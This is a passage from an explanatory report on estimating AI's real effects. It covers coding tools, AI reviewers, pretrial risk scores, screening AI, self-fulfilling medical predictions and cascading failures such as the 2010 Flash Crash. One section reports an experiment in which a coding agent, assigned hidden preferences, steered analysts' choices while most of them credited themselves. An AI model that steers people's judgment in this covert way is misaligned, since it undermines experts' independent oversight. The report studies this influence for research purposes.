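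The statistical model also adjusts for the amount of code in each project, although Cursor changes that amount. Code size is therefore a mediator, and holding it fixed leaves out the complexity that comes simply from having more code, which maintainers also have to deal with.

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied the same method to coding agents, which can write whole pull requests with little supervision. They dated adoption from a project's first pull request by an agent. In 401 projects with no earlier sign of an AI editor, commits rose by 36% and lines added by 77%. In 117 projects that already used an AI editor, commits rose by only 3%, which could easily be due to chance, and by the sixth month their estimated output had fallen below that of comparison projects. Complexity rose in both groups, by 35% and 43% respectively. Warnings rose by 18%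 and 19%, though the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

Popularity, rather than earlier use of an AI editor, may explain why agents added little speed in the projects with editors. Those projects had a median of 423 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), against 68 for the others, and busy projects may merge agents' work more cautiously whatever tools they used before. The parallel trends assumption is also doubtful here, because complexity in the projects with editors was already significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request. The study also included only adopters with at least ten agent pull requests, which leaves out teams that tried an agent once and gave up.

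These averages combine very different projects. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same data, comparing projects with and without stored instructions for their AI tools. Among projects with no earlier AI editor, complexity rose by 53% in those without instructions and 27% in those with them. The instructions may have helped, or careful teams may be more likely to write them. Some teams may also have added them only after an agent caused problems. Judging by the standard errors, and treating the two estimates as independent, a gap this large would occur by chance nearly one time in five. The paper presents the result as a hypothesis to test.

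### Who does the reviewing

Complexity inside a project mostly affects its own developers, at least at first. Researchers have to follow individual people to find out whether AI use by some contributors creates extra work for others.

In June 2021, GitHub released a preview of Copilot, which suggests code as a developer types. GitHub endorsed the tool for five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript, but not for others such as Java and C++. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) compared projects in the endorsed languages with projects in the others, from a year before the preview to a year after. All 2,755 projects were owned by Microsoft, whose staff were likely to have early access. The preview began on the same date for everyone, so the problem with staggered adoption does not arise.

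Lines added rose by 17.7% and pull requests by 4.3% in projects in the endorsed languages. Contributors also made 2.4% more follow-up commits to pull requests they had submitted, after adjusting for the number of pull requests. Xu and colleagues treat this rework as a sign that first versions were further from what the projects required.

Xu and colleagues then followed 1,699 contributors, grouped into quartiles by their number of commits before the preview. In the least active quartile, commits rose by 43.5% and pull requests by 17.7%. Among the core contributors, who made up the most active quartile, commits fell by 19% and reviews rose by 6.5%. They conclude that newcomers' AI-assisted code drew experienced developers away from their own work.

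The rise in reviews is the weakest part of this account. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 14%, so the data are compatible with no change. The estimated rise is also small, at around ten extra reviews a year per core contributor, compared with a loss of 164 commits. For the reviews to explain the whole loss, each would have to take as much time as about 16 commits.

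Another explanation is *regression to the mean*. With or without Copilot, people who were unusually busy one year tend to be less busy the next, and unusually quiet people tend to become busier. Comparing each quarter with the same quarter of the control group would correct for this, but the study's equations include no separate trend for each quarter. Some of the 19% fall and the 43.5% rise may therefore have nothing to do with AI. Xu and colleagues also could not see who used Copilot, so anything else that affected Python and JavaScript differently from Java and C++ in those two years could distort the results.

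AI may create more work for reviewers, but it might also take over some of that work. In February 2025 GitHub introduced Copilot Reviewer, which comments on pull requests but leaves the decision to a human. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers who began using it at different times with 1,902 who did not use it. After adopting it, maintainers reviewed 10% more pull requests, with 14% more comments on each.

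The source of the extra work changed over time. Pull requests from human accounts jumped in the first month, then fell, eventually to below the comparison group's level, while those from bots kept rising. Most of these bots were programs that follow fixed rules, not AI agents. Pull requests from humans were merged slightly faster when the AI had reviewed them, and those from bots were merged more slowly. But these last two results compare pull requests that received an AI review with those that did not, and maintainers may have asked for AI reviews on particular kinds of change.

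The main threat is that maintainers chose when to adopt the AI reviewer. Someone preparing a major release might turn it on because they expect many more pull requests, which would produce the same kind of jump in the first month. The researchers excluded each maintainer's first AI-reviewed pull request, but this would not remove the effect of a busy month.

Interference could also exaggerate the effect. Suppose two maintainers share a project, and the one with the AI reviewer does 10 reviews that the other would have done. The first maintainer's total rises by 10 and the second's falls by 10. The difference-in-differences estimate would then be 20 extra reviews, although the project has no more reviews than before.

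### When there is no unaffected group

By 2025, AI tools were so common that few open-source projects could serve as a comparison group. Researchers can instead compare a project with a forecast of its own future. In the earlier example, suppose a forecast from past data correctly predicts that, without AI, adopters would reach 110 commits and non-adopters 90. Subtracting these forecasts from the actual figures of 130 and 95 gives effects of 20 commits for adopters and 5 for non-adopters, which difference-in-differences could not separate.

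*Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini, 2026) shows that researchers can use forecasts to estimate a treatment's effects even when it affects every unit, without assuming anything about how the effects spread. But they have to assume that the outcome would have stayed predictable without the treatment, which becomes less believable the further ahead they forecast. If something else had added 4 commits to each group that year, a forecast-based estimate would wrongly include them in the effect of AI, whereas difference-in-differences would cancel them out.

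Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, used forecasts to test maintainers' complaints that AI-written contributions were overwhelming them. (A DDoS attack disables a website by flooding it with requests.) They collected about 1.2 million pull requests from 294 popular projects, covering 2023 to 2025. They treated 2025 as the year when AI-assisted contributions became routine, and forecast it from the previous two years with a *Bayesian structural time series*. In its simplest form, this model is

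yₜ = μₜ + εₜ,  μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + ηₜ.

Here yₜ is the number of pull requests in week t, and μₜ is the underlying level. εₜ is noise that affects only one week, such as a public holiday, while ηₜ is a change that carries over into later weeks. The model estimates the level and the usual size of both kinds of change from the 2023 and 2024 data. It then simulates many versions of 2025 in which the same pattern continues. Their average is the modelled counterfactual, and their spread shows how far 2025 could have differed from it by chance.

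The projects received 6.8% more pull requests in 2025 than the model predicted, or about 520 extra a week. The share of pull requests they merged was about 1% below the forecast. For people who contributed to a project only once, the share was 18% below the forecast, at roughly four in ten instead of one half.

One-time contributors, the group most often blamed for slop, accounted for only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week. Nearly all the rest came from repeat contributors. The increase may also have been concentrated in a few projects. Kibana, Elastic's data tool, averaged 364 pull requests a week in 2024 and 545 in 2025, an increase equal to about a third of the total excess. Across all 294 projects, the excess averages fewer than two pull requests per project per week, which is only a nuisance for most teams.

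The 6.8% figure is an effect of AI only if nothing else made 2025 different. Models of this kind often include related data series that the event did not affect, so that a general boom would raise the forecast too. Afroz and colleagues had no such series and forecast each measure only from its own past. They acknowledge that growth in GitHub itself, or a broader change in who takes part in open source, could have contributed. The weak job market may also have contributed, since some maintainers suspected people of collecting contributions for their CVs. Developers already used Copilot and ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, so the baseline also includes some AI use.

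As a placebo test, the researchers pretended that the change had come in January 2024. They found no significant effect on pull requests at that date, which makes it less likely that the later rise continued an old trend. They did find effects on *issues*, the reports in which users describe bugs or ask for features, so the apparent 8% fall in issues in 2025 is unreliable. The test also can't detect a new influence that arrived in 2025 together with AI.

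### What tests of the code would have shown

All of these studies find that projects produce or receive more code when AI tools arrive, and most find that the code takes more work to maintain or bring up to standard. The extra output disappeared within two months for Cursor but lasted at least six months in projects whose first AI tool was an agent. The three papers' agreement on complexity is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The two studies of agents use the same projects, and all three papers share several researchers and rely on the same code checker, so a flaw in that checker would affect all of them.

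Tests of correctness would have missed much of this, because code can become more complex without scoring lower on a test. The rework that followed Copilot's preview could include changes to code that worked but did not fit the project's standards. One maintainer quoted by Afroz and colleagues complained of pull requests "that compile but are unreviewable". The same can happen inside a company. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that the load on each reviewer at a software firm doubled, while the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat.

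For some contributions, a test of correctness would have given the right warning. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, paid rewards to people who reported security flaws. By July 2025, after a surge of AI-generated reports, only about 5% of submissions were valid. Checking the reports would have shown that most were wrong, but that work fell to the maintainers, who ended the rewards in January 2026.

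## What happens when professionals act on an AI system's advice?

A judge who receives a risk score, or a doctor who receives an alert, gets only a short prediction, whereas open-source maintainers can read the code that an AI tool wrote. The judge or doctor then makes a decision, and a jail or hospital ward carries it out. An accurate prediction changes nothing if the judge would have made the same decision without it, and it does harm if it leads a doctor to withhold a treatment that would have worked.

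### Evaluating the intervention

Developers usually test a predictive tool on past records held out of its training and report how often its predictions were right. Liu and colleagues want institutions to treat introducing such a tool as a policy change and to estimate its effect on decisions and outcomes. On this view, institutions should also compare the tool with other uses of the same money, because a better ranking of who should get scarce help may achieve less than providing more help.

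Results from tools in use vary widely. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used predictions raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils will drop out found little or no effect. Another trial randomly gave caseworkers access to a tool that recommended a programme for each job seeker, but they largely ignored it. In an outside test, a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of patients with the condition even though it produced alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Staff who see that many alerts may stop responding to the correct ones.

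After New Jersey introduced pretrial risk assessments in 2017, far fewer defendants were in jail awaiting trial. But Liu and colleagues point out that prosecutors in many places were changing their practices in the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from each change.

### The path through the decision

Even a randomised trial of a tool does not show how the tool produces its effects. *Mediation analysis* tries to divide an effect into the part that passes through a mediator, here the professional's decision, and the part that does not.

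Suppose a hospital tests a sepsis alert. Let M(1) be the doctor's decision with the alert and M(0) the decision without it. Y(a, m) is the patient's outcome with alert status a and decision m. The overall effect of the alert is

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] + [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))].

The first bracket is the *indirect effect*, which comes from the change in the doctor's decision. The second is the *direct effect*, which covers everything else the alert does, such as prompting nurses to check the patient more often. (This is a different "direct effect" from the one in the market with two firms.)

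By randomising the alert, researchers can estimate the sum of the two brackets but not the size of each. Both contain Y(1, M(0)), the outcome a patient would have if the doctor saw the alert but made the same decision as without it. If the alert changes the doctor's decision, nobody can observe that outcome. Researchers have to infer it by comparing patients who received different decisions, but doctors do not make those decisions at random.

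The invented trial below has 1,000 patients in each group, half of them severely ill. Early treatment reduces the risk of death among severely ill patients from 40% to 30%. Mildly ill patients have a 4% risk and get no early treatment. Doctors can see at the bedside who is severely ill, but the hospital's records don't show it.

| | Severely ill, treated | Severely ill, untreated | Mildly ill, untreated | Deaths |
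|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without alerts | 200 | 300 | 500 | 200 |
| With alerts | 400 | 100 | 500 | 180 |

The alert prevents 20 deaths, all of them because doctors treat 200 more patients. Only the alerts were randomised, so severity still confounds the relationship between treatment and death. Among patients with alerts, 30% of those treated died, compared with 10% of those untreated. An analyst who took this 20-percentage-point difference as the effect of treatment and applied it to the 200 extra treatments would wrongly conclude that the alert caused 40 deaths through doctors' decisions and prevented 60 in some other way.

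Recording severity would solve the problem here. Researchers could also use the random alert as an instrument for treatment, just as brand headquarters was an instrument for pricing software. Dividing 20 prevented deaths by 200 extra treatments gives the correct reduction of 10 percentage points, but this assumes that the alert has no direct effect on deaths.

### Risk scores in a Wisconsin court

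When US police arrest someone, a judge may release them on a signature bond, which is a written promise to return to court, or require cash bail. Many courts give judges the Public Safety Assessment, a set of scores that use a defendant's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analysed early data from a randomised trial of the assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge received the scores along with the usual papers in some cases, chosen in effect at random, and decided without the scores in the rest.

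Providing the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There was only suggestive evidence that the scores made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

The average could still hide better decisions for some defendants and worse ones for others. Imai and colleagues therefore distinguished defendants who would commit a new crime only if released, those who would commit one whatever the judge decided, and those who would not commit one in either case. A strict decision prevents crime only in the first group. Nobody can observe which defendants belong to that group, so the researchers assumed that their data included every common cause of the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. The same kind of assumption failed in the sepsis example. A judge may notice something in the courtroom that is never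 recorded in the data, such as a relative who has come to take the defendant home.

The follow-up, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), avoids this assumption. It considers two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who then commits a crime, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have committed no crime if released. Court records show only the first kind. But randomisation makes the share of defendants who would commit no crime if released about the same with and without the scores, so researchers can work out how much the scores change the rate of the second kind.

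Suppose that in every 1,000 cases without scores, the judge releases 700 defendants, of whom 560 commit no crime and 140 do. With scores, the judge releases 680, of whom 550 commit no crime and 130 do. Releases that end in a crime fall by 10, but so do releases of harmless defendants. Because both groups contain equally many harmless defendants, 10 more of them must have faced cash bail when the judge had scores, so the total number of mistakes is unchanged. This calculation again requires that the scores affect defendants only through the judge's decision, which is plausible if defendants don't know whether the judge saw a score.

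When applied to the real data, the method did not show that having the scores made the judge's bail decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone. This is harder because when the algorithm recommended release but the judge required bail, nobody knows how the defendant would have behaved if released without bail. They could still calculate limits on the number of mistakes, and concluded that replacing the judge with the risk assessment, or with a language model, would have made decisions less accurate.

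The trial took place in only one county. The risk assessment is a simple points system, and a better tool might have a larger effect. Interference between cases could also have hidden an effect. A judge who sees the scores in half of all cases may learn which factors raise or lower them, and apply the same reasoning to the other half.

### More cancers found, and fewer missed

In breast screening, accuracy and patients' outcomes can improve by different amounts. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without an older kind of computer-aided detection software. The six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used it.

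Newer software did better in MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, two read those with the highest scores, and the radiologists decided which women to call back. Radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the standard group, and did 44% less reading.

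Finding more cancers does not by itself help patients, because some would never have caused symptoms and others would have been caught in time at the next screening. The trial therefore also counted *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening is due. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet*, reported 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard screening group. This showed that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse than standard screening, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more.

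The trial's measure of accuracy improved more clearly. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening finds:

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5% with AI,  262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8% without.

Most of this gain comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%, even though screening would have missed just as many cancers. Interval cancers are closer to what matters to patients, but they too are a surrogate for deaths that may occur many years later.

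### Fifty analysts and a coin

The court and screening trials randomised whether professionals received help from a tool. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an experiment published by Anthropic in October 2026, instead randomised which option the tool favoured. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference to analyse data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should extend an advisory programme to all its members or close it.

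*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices of method in the task, each with two defensible options. Analysts could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and could compare farms' yield levels or use difference-in-differences. They could assess all the cooperative's farms or only those in the programme, and could weight farms equally or by production. A separate coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The agent then made the best honest case for its option, and the analysts did not know that anyone had assigned it a preference.

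Analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the method choices. If the agent had no influence, the figure would be about 50%. Assuming analysts follow the agent equally often whichever option it favours, 86% choose option A when the agent favours A and 14% choose A when it favours B, an effect of 72 percentage points. For the final recommendation, the Romanian news agency Mediafax reports that 54% of analysts supported extending the programme when the agent favoured doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative.

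That difference is only 18 points, or 17 in the study's main statistical model, with a p-value of 0.069. According to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, this p-value comes from a one-sided test, which counts only results in the expected direction as evidence of an effect. A two-sided test would give about 0.14. With only about 25 analysts in each group, the true effect could be zero or more than 40 points.

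The 72-point effect on the method and the 18-point effect on the recommendation come from different coin flips, so comparing them doesn't show that the agent's influence shrank between the two steps. The 18 points measure how much analysts' recommendations changed when the agent argued for a different recommendation, not how much they changed because the agent had argued for a different method.

An invented example shows how large that second influence could be. Suppose the cooperative will extend the programme only if it raises yields by at least 4%, and that difference-in-differences estimates a 6% gain while comparing levels estimates 2%. Suppose also that analysts follow the agent's choice of method 86% of the time and then recommend whatever their estimate implies. If the agent switches from comparing levels to difference-in-differences, the share of analysts recommending extension rises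 by 72 points, from 14% to 86%, even though the agent's arguments about the recommendation itself have no effect.

The real data are consistent with something like this. The researchers explained the agent's weaker influence on recommendations by noting that analysts by then had numerical results and a threshold to compare them with. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent may therefore have influenced the conclusion mainly through the choice of method, although 50 analysts are too few to measure that path precisely.

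Asking analysts how they reached their decisions would not have revealed this influence. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The Transmitter describes a similar result that predates AI agents. Researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The prices influenced both groups' valuations equally strongly, but the professionals largely denied this, while the students admitted it.

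Following the agent was not a mistake in this experiment, because every option was defensible and a good argument is a reason to change one's mind. The effect is probably larger than in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately gave the agent strong preferences. The analysts also had no experience of farming, as Wright (2026) points out in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, and someone who has run a cooperative might have firmer views about which farms should count.

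Another 11 analysts chose to work without AI. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 analysts with the agent, and six of the 11 made serious errors, compared with three of the 50. The analysts who declined the agent had less experience on average, which confounds the comparison, so these figures don't establish that the agent improved the work.

One suggested remedy is to ask experts for their opinion before the agent gives its own, but the experiment gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough. Among analysts who had already taken a side on a method, 60% switched when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. The researchers also suggest having the agent argue for both options, which would leave more of the choice to the expert.

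The influence matters more if many teams use the same model. If ten teams analyse a programme independently, agreement among nine of them is good evidence. If all ten follow the same agent's preference for one method, their agreement may give a government little more evidence than a single analysis would. This study randomised the preference separately for each analyst, so it measures the influence but cannot show this kind of false consensus.

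### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

Advice also changes the data that people later use to judge it. If a doctor treats a patient because of a forecast, the patient's outcome reflects both the forecast and the treatment. Machine learning researchers have called this *performative prediction* since a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues.

In an ordinary test, the data stay the same whichever model a developer tries. With performative prediction, each model θ produces its own distribution of data, D(θ), because people act on its forecasts. Its average error after it comes into use is

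PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where Z is a patient's data and outcome, and ℓ measures the error of the model's forecast. A model can reduce this error by predicting better, or by causing the outcomes that it predicts.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients with a certain cancer have fast-growing tumours and half have slow-growing ones. At first every patient receives an intensive treatment, and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive for two years, compared with 80% of those with slow-growing ones. A model trained on these records predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will probably die within two years and the others will probably survive. Doctors then stop giving the treatment to patients with fast-growing tumours, because it is harsh and seems futile for them. Their two-year survival rate falls from 40% to 20%.

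| | Survive, fast tumour | Survive, slow tumour | Model's predictions that prove right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 40% | 80% | 70% |
| Only slow tumours treated | 20% | 80% | 80% |

The model has led to the deaths of 20 in every 100 patients with fast tumours, but its accuracy has risen from 70% to 80%. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would see the increase as a success.

Checking *calibration*, the agreement between predicted and actual rates, would at first reveal a problem, because the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survive. But the usual response is to retrain the model on recent data. The new model would predict 20%, and doctors would continue to withhold the treatment, so the prediction would remain accurate. In the theory of performative prediction, such a model is *performatively stable*, which means that retraining it on data collected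 while it is in use returns the same model, whether or not patients are better off.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe models of this kind in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for making decisions. If its predictions match the outcomes in both periods, patients with any given prediction fare no better on average after the model is introduced than before.

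### Monitoring a model that people act on

A useful model can look worse after its introduction, and a harmful one can look better, because professionals act on the predictions and change the outcomes. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that predicts which patients will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians tend to give the patients it flags a follow-up appointment after five days. If the appointments prevent readmissions, many of the model's correct warnings will look like false alarms.

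Evaluating the model only on flagged patients who had no appointment is still misleading, because clinicians choose who gets one. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 60 frail and 40 stronger. Without an appointment, 80% of the frail patients and 30% of the stronger ones would return to hospital, or 60 patients in total. The model's *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged patients who would return without follow-up, is therefore 60%. Clinicians give appointments to 50 of the frail patients and 10 of the stronger ones. Among those without appointments, 8 of the 10 frail patients and 9 of the 30 stronger ones return. That is 17 out of 40, or 42.5%, so the model appears to have deteriorated.

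The weighting method that Aronow and Samii used for exposures corrects this. A frail patient had a one-in-six chance of receiving no appointment, so each one counts six times. A stronger patient had a three-in-four chance, so each counts 4/3 times. The weighted number of readmissions is

8 × 6 + 9 × 4/3 = 60,

out of a weighted total of 100 patients, which gives the correct 60%. The correction works only if the hospital records frailty and everything else that influences both the clinicians' choice and the outcome. It also fails if clinicians give every frail patient an appointment, because then no frail patient is left to represent the others.

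The hospital could instead remove both problems by assigning appointments to some patients at random. But clinicians may reasonably refuse to leave a frail patient's care to chance, so random assignment suits cases where they are unsure whether an appointment would help.

A monitoring system repeats such an estimate as new patients arrive. It calculates a running statistic and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a limit, which the hospital sets to keep false alarms rare. Feng and colleagues compare three standards for the model. The hospital can require good predictive values on average, which is easy to explain but can hide a decline in a group such as older patients. It can require good predictive values in each of several groups, which takes more data. The strictest standard is that the model must not be overconfident for any kind of patient. This can reveal a problem sooner, but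 an alarm may mean only that the model was slightly wrong about a small group from the start.

The harmful cancer model would still pass an accuracy test that adjusted for doctors' decisions, because its original prediction of 40% survival was right for patients who received the treatment. Doctors lacked a second prediction, of 20% survival without the treatment. The readmission model that Feng and colleagues describe gives a separate forecast for each treatment option, so a clinician can see what difference the treatment is likely to make. These forecasts are causal estimates, so developers need either randomised data or good records of why past patients received their treatment.

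A hospital can also check for harm by withholding the model's predictions from doctors for a small random share of patients. In the cancer example, doctors without the prediction would continue to treat fast tumours, and 40% of those patients would survive, compared with 20% of fast-tumour patients whose doctors saw it. The hospital would have to begin the comparison when it introduces the model, because after a year of seeing poor forecasts for fast tumours, doctors might stop treating them even when they could not see the prediction. Both groups would then have the same low survival.

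## Can effects on shared infrastructure be predicted before deployment?

Operators of shared infrastructure can find weak points before deploying AI, but they can't forecast well how far a failure will spread. A hospital can withhold an AI model's predictions for a random share of patients and compare the results. The operator of a power grid or a stock exchange has only one system and can't let it fail dozens of times to find out whether AI makes failures worse, so it has to rely on past failures, small tests and simulations.

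### How failures spread

In a *cascading failure*, the failure of one component causes others to fail. (The cascade that Neumann and Singh want auditors to examine is broader, because it can do harm while every component works as intended.) A component can depend on another physically, as a data centre depends on the grid for electricity, or through shared data. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, point out that false sensor readings can lead a grid's control centre to make wrong decisions, which cause further failures. Dependence can also be organisational. If two companies rely on the same contractor for repairs, one may have to wait.

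A common supplier can make organisations fail together even if they have no dealings with each other. Two banks that use the same cloud provider or AI model might stop processing payments at the same time, and a diagram of the payments between them would not show why.

Failures can also spread because the remaining components have to take on the failed component's work. Suppose three servers share a website's traffic and each can handle 100 requests per second. If each receives 60 and one fails, the other two receive 90 each and keep working. If each receives 70 and one fails, the other two receive 105 each, and the whole site goes down. An AI tool that raises traffic from 60 to 70 requests per server therefore seems harmless until a server fails.

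Power grids combine several of these dependencies. Darius and colleagues at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, imagine a grid in which AI agents trade electricity. A favourable forecast leads a few agents to buy, which raises the price. Other agents buy because the price is rising, and news of the rise attracts still more buyers. The price then no longer reflects the actual supply and demand for electricity, and can suddenly collapse.

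The Fraunhofer study classifies such risks but does not measure them. It groups them by the structure of the interactions, not by the type of model or application, according to Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* (January 2026). The study also contains a second scenario, about welfare services, and a graphical notation for drawing how agents interact. Its evidence of herding in energy markets comes from earlier research, including a study of how traders behaved during large oil price swings. An operator could use the Fraunhofer study to decide what to test, but not to estimate how likely a blackout is.

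### A branching model

The simplest model of a cascade assumes that each failure triggers R further failures on average. The first failure triggers R others, those trigger R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

| Estimated R | Expected total failures | Expected total if R is really 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 2.2 |
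| 0.80 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 20 | no limit |

An error of 0.05 in R hardly matters when R is 0.5, but it makes the forecast useless when R is close to 1. Errors of this size are hard to avoid. Suppose an operator has records of 100 failures, which directly triggered 90 others, so the estimate of R is 0.9. If the number that each failure triggers varies randomly (following a Poisson distribution), the 95% confidence interval for R runs from about 0.71 to 1.09. The expected total could then be as low as 3.5 failures, or limited only by the number of components in the system. Narrowing the range to between 8.4 and 12.3 failures would take records of about 10,000 failures, and the system would probably have changed before the operator had collected them.

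A short pilot can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose an AI tool raises R from 0.8 to 0.9. The average cascade doubles from 5 failures to 10, but the share of failures that trigger nothing further falls only from 45% to 41%, which a pilot could easily miss. When R is 0.9, more than half of all cascades involve at most two failures, so the average of 10 comes largely from a few very big cascades.

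Real cascades can be worse than the model predicts because R can rise during a cascade. In the three-server example, each failure leaves more work for the remaining servers and makes the next failure more likely.

### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The trading programs of the time were far simpler than today's AI, but they left very detailed records, so the crash is a good test of whether researchers can identify causes in a closely connected system.

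*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two US regulators, the CFTC and SEC, is the official account. Investors were already nervous about European government debt when a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

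Fast automated traders bought many of the contracts and then began selling them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If traders who pass the same contracts back and forth raise the volume from 10,000 to 20,000 a minute, a program that sells 9% of the volume increases its sales from 900 to 1,800 a minute, even though there are no new buyers. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, after which the price of E-Minis began to recover.

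By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms' trading systems had stopped automatically when prices passed preset thresholds. Some dealers who normally filled customers' orders themselves sent them to the public exchanges instead, where few buyers remained. These steps protected the firms that took them but increased the load on the exchanges. Some shares traded for a penny and others for as much as $100,000.

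The selling program did what its user had told it to do, so a test of the program alone might have found nothing wrong. According to a New York Times article quoted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), Barclays Capital supplied the program, which was widely used, but the fund company chose the settings. In an earlier sale of at least this size, the same company used methods that took price and time into account, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May, selling that many took 20 minutes. The comparison suggests that the settings mattered, although the two days also differed in other ways.

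Before the pause, investors who were reducing their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts than other investors bought. The program made about 35,000 of those sales. Subtracting them removes the excess, but this supports blaming the program only if other investors would have bought as much without it, and some may have bought only because the price was falling. The program also sold about 40,000 contracts after the pause, while prices were rising, so its selling was not enough to cause a crash without a shortage of buyers. The official report attributes the crash to the combination of the program's selling and that shortage.

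### What remains disputed about the crash

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues also examined the role of fast traders in *The Flash Crash*, using confidential records that linked every E-Mini trade from 3 to 6 May to the accounts that made it, over 15,000 in all. Among the accounts that bought and sold throughout the day while holding few contracts, they classified the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. The second-by-second relationship between these accounts' holdings and prices did not change during the crash. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

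This does not rule out harm from the fast traders, because behaviour that is harmless on a calm day can make a crash worse. Kirilenko and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from the relationship between prices and holdings, since each affects the other. Their wording also changed between versions of the paper. In May 2011 they concluded that fast traders had not triggered the crash but had made the day's turbulence worse. In May 2014 they wrote that fast traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". In the abstract of the later journal article, they report only that the fast traders' trading pattern did not change.

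In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, examined the orders waiting in the market as well as completed trades. They found that large numbers of orders far from the current price, like those Sarao had placed, had almost no relation to later prices, and concluded that the crash would probably have happened without him. But they could not rule out that some firm's program had reacted to his orders, because they could not see the programs' rules.

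Menkveld and Yueshen offer a different explanation in a third paper of the same name. Traders normally keep prices in line across exchanges by buying on one and selling on another, and this activity may have broken down. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. This is consistent with the breakdown causing the crash, but a sudden shortage of buyers could have caused both.

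Even the effect of the five-second pause is uncertain. Aldrich and colleagues found that some trade reports began to arrive late when the crash started. Shortly after the pause, the data feed began to label these reports as late, and prices recovered. The labels may have helped prices recover by reassuring traders, or the delays may only have been a symptom of heavy trading.

Aldrich and colleagues compare the market that day to a physical system near a critical point, where any of millions of actions could have set off the fall. In the branching model, this corresponds to an R close to 1. Nobody could have predicted which order would start the crash, but the danger was visible. By 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the large sale began, the value of waiting orders to buy E-Minis had fallen 55% since the morning.

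### An AI agent and a cloud outage

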